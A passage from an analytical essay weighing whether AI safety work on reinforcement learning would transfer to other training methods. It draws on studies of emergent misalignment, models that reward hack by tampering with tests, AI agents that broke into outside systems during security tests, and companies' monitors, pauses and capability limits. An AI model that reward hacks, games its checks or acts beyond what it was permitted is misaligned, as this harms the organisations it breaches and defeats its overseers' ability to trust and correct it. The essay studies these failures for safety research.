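An ordinary precaution removed most of the misalignment, which is good news for developers. But nearly a quarter of it remained, and that came from light supervised training, which suggests that avoiding RL is not enough to prevent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong run that produced a model that fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of stopping early. A model can perform a task well without matching every detail of the examples, and the misalignment may develop as it fits the remaining details.

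Zhang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, with some questions bringing it out far more than others. They recorded the network's internal activity as it read each question before the narrow training, and from this they could partly predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The predictions were far from perfect, but they worked to some extent even with recordings from the purely pretrained model, so some of what determines where a model will go wrong seems to be present after pretraining. The narrow training also shifted the network's activity in fairly similar ways on the coding examples and the unrelated questions, which fits the idea that the model changed in one general way rather than in many separate ways.

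Cohen and Hutter can explain these results without giving up their view. An imitator trained on the work of a programmer who leaves security holes in other people's software should come to resemble that programmer, who might well give nasty answers. Byrnes said that language models pick up ordinary decency from human text, and they could pick up ordinary malice the same way. The researchers also deliberately chose bad examples, and they measured answers to questions, which are very different from persistent plans to gain power.

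The results still count against a simple version of the objection, that imitators copy only the recorded behaviour. Training on flawed code changed the model's character in a way the trainers hadn't asked for. An imitator's behaviour in a new situation depends on what sort of person it infers from the recordings, and a developer who doesn't know what it has inferred can't be sure what it will do.

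However, this should not be called misalignment without RL, because a finished model such as GPT-4o has already been through all of its developer's training when outsiders fine-tune it. The earlier stages may have made it more or less susceptible. A fairer test of pure imitation would apply the same narrow training to models that had only been pretrained.

### Models that learn to cheat for reward

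RL can produce the same kind of spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models that learn to reward hack, meaning they get the reward without doing the task properly. A programming model might do this by tampering with the tests that check its code.

As models began to hack, their scores on separate tests of misalignment clearly worsened. Scores did not worsen in runs where the model never discovered how to hack. So training with rewards wasn't enough by itself to produce the wider misbehaviour, and the model also had to learn to cheat. The runs where the model learned to hack may have differed in other ways, so the comparison between runs shows only a correlation, but it fits the timing within each run.

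The researchers also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they added instructions during training that presented hacking as acceptable in that setting. The models still learned to hack, but the instructions limited the damage to their general behaviour. On the wider tests, they behaved much like models that had never learned to hack.

This suggests that the meaning of the rewarded behaviour matters, as well as the reward. A child who takes a biscuit after hearing that anyone may have one learns something different from a child who takes it in secret. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code may infer what kind of system it is from what it has learned to do. If so, supervised training and RL would be two ways of teaching a habit, and the danger would depend on the habit and how the model understands it.

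The researchers then tried to build the same protection into the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on artificial documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief far more often afterwards, even when they argued with it or tried to trick it, and it described its own hacks more favourably. But the documents did not protect it against the wider misalignment. The beliefs the model expressed about hacking were a poor guide to how learning to hack would affect it, so asking a model about its aims may not be a reliable way to check them.

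Turner could fairly say that training had rewarded the hacking directly, as he said of the boat-racing game. The spread to other tests is harder to explain as a simple habit, but it still isn't evidence that a model would try to secure its reward permanently, as Cohen fears.

### From these models to a superintelligence

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down for more capable systems. They distinguished the errors they had measured from deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which they said their models weren't powerful enough to do. A curve fitted to models that exploit a proxy's mistakes by accident may not predict the behaviour of a model that looks for them. The formulas could also be too pessimistic, because a more capable system might understand what people meant well enough to avoid the mistakes.

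Most experiments with a gold model leave out one source of error by design. According to leogao, three things can go wrong when developers train a model on people's preferences. The proxy and the resulting model may fail in situations unlike the training data, the proxy may not capture the data properly, and the data may not reflect what people really want. The 2022 experiment removed the third problem by letting a gold model define quality, and leogao thought this problem plausibly contained most of the difficulty of choosing the right objective. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to position itself so that, on camera, it only looked as if it was grasping a ball. A superintelligence would give people far more answers that they couldn't check.

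Evidence from the most capable models is more relevant but harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation was scored. That sounds rather like the behaviour Cohen predicts from RL agents. But developers train such models with several methods, and the attack doesn't show which one was responsible or whether the behaviour needed all of them.

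To separate the effects of the training methods, researchers would have to teach the same bad habit to several copies of one pretrained model, some by demonstrations and some by reward. They would need to match how often each copy misbehaved on the task before comparing how far the misbehaviour spread. None of the experiments on insecure code or reward hacking described here does this. Such an experiment would be feasible with small models, and developers would learn more from it about which method to choose than from another demonstration that either method can go wrong. It would also have to include long tasks, because a model answering one question at a time has little opportunity to show whether it plans far ahead.

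## Whether work done now would still help if the method changed

Nearly all the experiments on how models exploit proxies and how bad habits spread used training methods that developers may abandon within a few years. A critic can therefore accept that a superintelligence would be hard to control and still object to research on the problem today, because researchers may be studying the wrong kind of system. The strength of this objection depends on transfer, the degree to which safety work on one kind of system helps with another.

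Loosemore thinks research on large-scale reinforcement learners doesn't transfer to anything else. In the comments under his essay, he wrote that such research is worthless because RL will never scale up, and that donors who pay for it are wasting their money. He considered it a truism of engineering that if a formalism doesn't work, nobody learns anything by theorising about a future version of it.

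The commenter who remembered the older worry about utility maximisers drew the opposite lesson, that work on reinforcement learners would probably be useful for whatever came next. Work on utility maximisers had still seemed useful after people switched to talking about reinforcement learners. For example, someone who found a way to alter a utility function so that a machine accepted correction could probably work out a matching change to reinforcement learning. The commenter therefore had little interest in why a particular way of motivating machines would fail, unless the same reason would also stop solutions developed for it from carrying over to other methods.

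Loosemore's main reason for doubting that RL will produce superintelligence is that it needs too much computing power and experience. A method that needs less of both could still pursue a badly chosen target. But the commenter's example is only a guess, since nobody in the discussion had a correction to transfer to a new method.

### Carnot engines and planets full of soup

Another commenter pointed out that engineers learn a lot from machines nobody can build. The Carnot engine is an imaginary heat engine with no friction or other waste. Its efficiency, the share of heat it turns into work, is:

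maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. This limit holds for every engine working between those two temperatures, including ones nobody has designed yet.

Loosemore replied that Carnot engines obviously apply to real systems, but that an abstraction doesn't become useful just by being abstract. He invented the "Quring Machine" to show this. It sends its input to a planet covered in primordial soup and waits for life to evolve, discover the input and build a computer to process it. If the planet fails, the machine tries another. Loosemore thinks RL on the scale of a whole mind involves a similarly absurd wait.

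It's a good joke, but it slightly supports his opponents' case. The Quring Machine gives the same answers as an ordinary computer, so Turing's result about whether programs finish applies to it too. A theorem about the answers would therefore carry over to ordinary computing, even though a study of the soup would be useless there.

Research on RL divides in the same way. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived on what human ratings can add is a bit like Carnot's, because it covers any way of choosing answers, as long as its assumptions hold. Cohen's story about the box and the camera assumes an agent that receives a reward signal while it works. If later systems receive no such signal, much of that analysis would no longer apply.

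Loosemore didn't object to RL in small parts of a mind, but he denied that anyone could learn much about the whole from those parts. He noted that computers work in binary at the lowest level but don't have to at higher levels. His argument is reasonable if RL is confined to a small, isolated circuit, but it fits current language models badly because RL adjusts the same network that does everything else. In *Shallow Beliefs*, when models learned to cheat for reward, their behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to the cheating.

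### Whether to wait for the design

Someone could accept that work can transfer to a new method and still think nobody can pick the right problems until the design is known. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed this view in a 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex. His readers had compared AI safety to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

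Alexander granted that work done in 2015 might one day look just as silly. He was more than 95% confident that AI would eventually far exceed human ability and that our survival would then depend on its goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that waiting would be unwise.

He argued that early researchers can work out which problems affect broad classes of minds without writing code for a machine of 2075, and he gave three examples. A reinforcement learner may seize control of its own reward. A machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs may obey anybody who threatens it with a big enough punishment, however unlikely the threat is (a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God). And a machine may carry out the literal words of an order rather than its intended meaning. He would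 have been very surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematical decision-making.

If RL will not produce superintelligence, the first example loses most of its importance and the others don't. His list has had mixed success. Language models turned out to be good at understanding what people mean by an order. But when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic partly blamed their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, which is fairly close to the third problem. The other failing Anthropic named was motivated reasoning, and neither failing has much to do with Pascal's Wager.

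Alexander also argued against leaving the work to later researchers, who would know much more about the design. One of his reasons was that their evidence could mislead them. Heroin affects rats much as it affects humans, but evolution never produced a defence against it, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make pure heroin. Similarly, a design can look fine in weak systems and fail in strong ones. This is a reasonable warning about waiting for experiments, but it applies equally to taking comfort or alarm from experiments on today's small models.

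Alexander's other reasons for starting early concern time. He thought AI might go from human level to far beyond it within months or even days, which would leave little time to test anything. Even without such a jump, the work could take longer than expected, as it did for researchers at a 1956 conference who gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. Philosophers had been discussing Pascal's Wager for 345 years without a fully general solution, while AI researchers' median forecast left 25 years until human-level AI. That last comparison is a strange argument for an early start, because if 345 years weren't enough, a few more may not help. Alexander's case is stronger for problems that people have barely tried to solve.

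### Christiano's reasons for starting early

In *The Steering Problem*, Christiano answers the same objection, that it seems premature to decide how to use human-level abilities before anyone has built them. He accepts that the work will be easier later and may turn out to be unnecessary. But he argues that adding researchers speeds up a field only so far, so a few people working for many years may achieve more than a large group working at the end.

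He added that the problem might be unexpectedly hard, and that studying it might help people understand AI in general. Researchers study prediction long before anyone can sell the results, and he thought steering should develop alongside it. He didn't expect machines to reproduce human abilities within a few decades, or without plenty of notice, but he thought the field was too young for confident forecasts, noting that fifteen years was a fifth of the history of modern computing.

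In his essay on Arbital, Christiano says he would stick with existing techniques even if unsupervised learning later took over. Many researchers hoped that unsupervised systems would discover human concepts by themselves, so that people could just tell them what to do. He thought this hope was reasonable but too vague to plan around. Suppose a system learns to recognise pictures that contain people. If developers train it on human labels, a better system will match those labels more closely, including their mistakes. Researchers hoped an unsupervised system would pick out the pictures that really contain people, even where the labellers were wrong. Christiano didn't want safety research to depend on that until someone had shown it could be done.

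Events have partly supported both sides. Pretraining gave models a good grasp of what people mean, as the optimists had hoped, but developers still needed fine-tuning and RL to make the models useful, one of the arrangements Christiano had described. Someone who had studied only RL would have missed the most important source of the models' abilities, but their work would still have been relevant to this later training.

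Later in 2016, Christiano made a more general case for studying "prosaic" AGI, meaning human-level AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of AGI being built this way at more than 10%. He thought the work was worthwhile whatever it found. If controlling such systems is easy, researchers can finish quickly and move on. If it is hard, they need to start early. If it is impossible, governments and companies need to know before they build such a system, because they could avoid the danger only by coordinating with each other.

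He also put a limit on how much anyone can gain by waiting to learn a missing detail. Suppose ten designs are possible and each would need completely different safety work. Researchers who prepare for the most likely design will be right with some probability p, so knowing the answer in advance could make their work at most 1/p times as valuable. That is at most twice as valuable if the most likely design has a 50% chance, and at most ten times as valuable if all ten are equally likely.

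The limit is correct for designs that somebody can already describe. It is much less helpful if the right design is one that nobody has thought of, because researchers can't prepare for it specifically. Christiano answered that the eventual system would probably share techniques with the prosaic one, so the argument again depends on whether work on the prosaic system would transfer.

### A worked estimate

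A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the value of today's work on RL is:

value = sum over routes of (probability of the route × transfer to that route)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that RL produces superintelligence, in which case the work applies fully (a transfer of 1), and a 50% chance that another method does, with a transfer of 0.3. In the remaining 20%, nobody builds a superintelligence and the work does nothing for control. The work's value is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, where 1 would mean it was certain to be fully relevant.

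Now suppose someone proves that RL will not produce superintelligence. The result depends on where RL's 30% goes:

| What happens | Chance of another method | Transfer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL is still possible | 50% | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| RL's 30% moves to another method | 80% | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| The two remaining routes share it in proportion | 71% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| It moves to no superintelligence | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
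| It moves to another method, but hardly anything transfers | 80% | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Superintelligence turns out to be very unlikely by any method | 3% | 0.3 | 0.009 |

In the table, ruling out RL reduces the value of the work by between about half and two-thirds. To bring that value near zero, a critic also has to show something else. Loosemore's claim about formalisms that don't scale would justify the fifth row, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, if held with great confidence, would justify the last.

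The calculation also shows that the choice of research may matter more than whether to do any. Suppose some other work, such as better ways to test a finished system, has a transfer of 0.6 to every kind of superintelligence. It is worth 0.48 before and after the proof, as long as RL's share moves to another method. The two kinds of work are about equally valuable before the proof, but the testing is worth twice as much afterwards, so researchers would have good reason to change projects.

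One of Christiano's timing arguments makes RL research more vulnerable to the critics. In 2016, he guessed that an hour of work on the problem might matter ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have had time to work on it. If the RL route is the early one, it should count ten times in the sum. The value is then 3.15, and it falls to 0.24 when RL is ruled out and its share moves to a later method. An argument that makes early work look very important can therefore make it depend almost entirely on one route. (If the early route is pretraining, the extra weight goes there.)

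The real numbers are unknown, and the calculation leaves out a lot. It doesn't include the benefits if superintelligence never comes, such as more reliable products, or the possibility that work on the wrong system might mislead people. It also groups all other methods together, although work done now would transfer much better to a method with a short RL stage at the end than to a machine with no training on outcomes.

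### What current work would carry over

Some current safety work depends on the training method much more than other work does. The ratings in this table are rough judgements about whether the work would still help with a later system trained without RL.

| Kind of work | Example | Likely transfer | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for reward exploitation | Repairing training tasks that reward cheating | Low | Developers train on rewards |
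| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can help with a bioweapon | Medium to high | The system does similar tasks |
| Containment and monitoring | Cutting training computers off from the internet | Medium to high | People control the computers it runs on |
| Theory | A limit on what human ratings can teach | Low to high | The theorem's assumptions hold |
| Institutions | Giving several people a veto over training | High | Identifiable organisations build the system |

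Fixes for reward exploitation are the most closely tied to RL. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's recommendations, which include using AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty tasks and adjusting the programs that score attempts so that they penalise cheating. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from those programs, so that training doesn't teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. This advice doesn't apply to a system with no scoring programs. Developers who rely on imitation could still look for examples that teach cheating, but they would need different tools, which was Berg's point about remedies.

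Evaluations test what a system does, so developers can often reuse them on a system trained another way. But tests can become outdated even when the method stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when employees used it, and that the company's existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on them. If tests can miss problems in the same company's next model, a transfer of 1 is too generous even for RL work applied to later RL systems.

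Theoretical work has an uneven record. Turner came to regret his work on the power-seeking theorems. The opening post of the forum discussion *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* says that most approaches to alignment, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, aren't relevant to AI built by scaling up existing methods. The writer admits to having no technical expertise, so the claim is weak evidence, but it describes the kind of failed transfer that Loosemore predicted.

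The work on human ratings is better evidence that research can stay useful when the method changes. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured under RL and search also appeared with DPO, which uses neither. The warning about over-optimising a proxy was still useful after both the task and the training method had changed. However, all of these methods learn from people's preferences, so this is weak evidence about a method that doesn't.

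### Rules about RL and rules about capability

The same question applies to developers' safety measures in 2026. Some took effect because a company was using RL, and others because a model had become capable of something dangerous.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, belongs mostly to the first kind. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make one for AI as rigorous as those for aviation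 or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models, as the Indian Express notes, so a company that reached superintelligence through pretraining and search would never have to write the document they require. But much of the process around that document has little to do with RL. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member has to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument. Senior reviewers then consider the report, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, and the company has to publish what it learns from serious incidents. OpenAI could apply these rules to another training method by changing a few words.

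Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the incidents with Claude, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). It also introduced a monitoring program that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the RL work had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until staff had checked them or updated the monitor. The pause wouldn't help a company that didn't use RL, but the monitor could watch any system that takes actions on a computer.

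OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its monitoring rule combines the two approaches, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains. The rule first applied to RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used software tools. When OpenAI decided that its newer Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use, whether or not the model was being trained.

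It makes sense that companies started with RL, because models try things out during RL, often with tools, before anyone knows how they will behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

Rules triggered by a model's capabilities apply however the model was trained. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025, Claude 4 Opus became the first model to trigger a stricter level of Anthropic's safeguards, because evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies include tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities, and conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

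Such rules fit the independence claim better, but they depend on measuring capability well. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code. OpenAI reports it as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a prediction loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the mathematical model about 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be roughly 50%. Under the proposal, companies would agree not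 to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Pachocki thinks modern AI gets its power mainly from training a very large predictor, and that RL and similar techniques bring out what the predictor can do. If so, perplexity is the right measure because it tracks how well the model predicts. But letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki's own post lists this weakness, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

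A limit based only on perplexity would therefore be tied to pretraining, much as a rule about RL runs is tied to RL. It could miss a machine like LeCun's, which might plan very well without predicting code. But Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says shared standards must "accommodate different technical approaches". The tests for biological weapons come closer to meeting that requirement than perplexity does.

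A rule that doesn't depend on the training method can still be abandoned. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe, and this promise didn't mention RL. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that nine months later the company still delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before new models could help research their successors. Both measures would make as much sense under another training method.

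### What else the effort could do

Even if some of the work transfers, people could spend the same money and talent on something with a surer result, such as vaccines. The value of 0.24 in the worked estimate doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't measure how much good the work does when it is relevant.

Alexander replied that the world had spent almost nothing on the problem. The boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned about ten times as much from one fight as people had spent on AI risk in all of history. This is a good answer to anyone who says that society can't afford the research, but not to someone choosing between AI safety and malaria, since the boxing money wasn't available for either. Alexander also claimed that the problem was as important as curing diseases, but he thought that a lack of money might no longer be holding the field back. He wanted more talented people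 to work on it.

Christiano's version relies on diminishing returns. In *The Steering Problem*, he estimates that basic AI research was a thousand to ten thousand times larger than research relevant to steering, so a newcomer could make rapid progress. Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. One more person then adds about 1/n in a field of n people, which is a thousand times as much in a field of 10 as in a field of 10,000. If progress in the two fields were equally valuable, a newcomer would still contribute far more in the small field, even with a transfer of 0.24.

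This argument was much stronger in 2014 than it is now. ITPro reports that Anthropic alone moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security in 2026, and OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. These resources would otherwise have gone mostly into AI products and research, so developers' spending on safety takes little from vaccines. The companies do give up speed, and OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". That gives them a reason to want rules that bind their rivals too. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, mentions a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

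For a donor or a university, the objection still has some force, especially against work specific to RL. Companies already have a commercial reason to stop their models from cheating in training, because customers don't want programs that only appear to work. They have less reason to fund theory about systems they aren't building, or outside bodies that could tell them to stop. An outsider who doubts that RL will produce superintelligence could fund either and lose little if the method changed.
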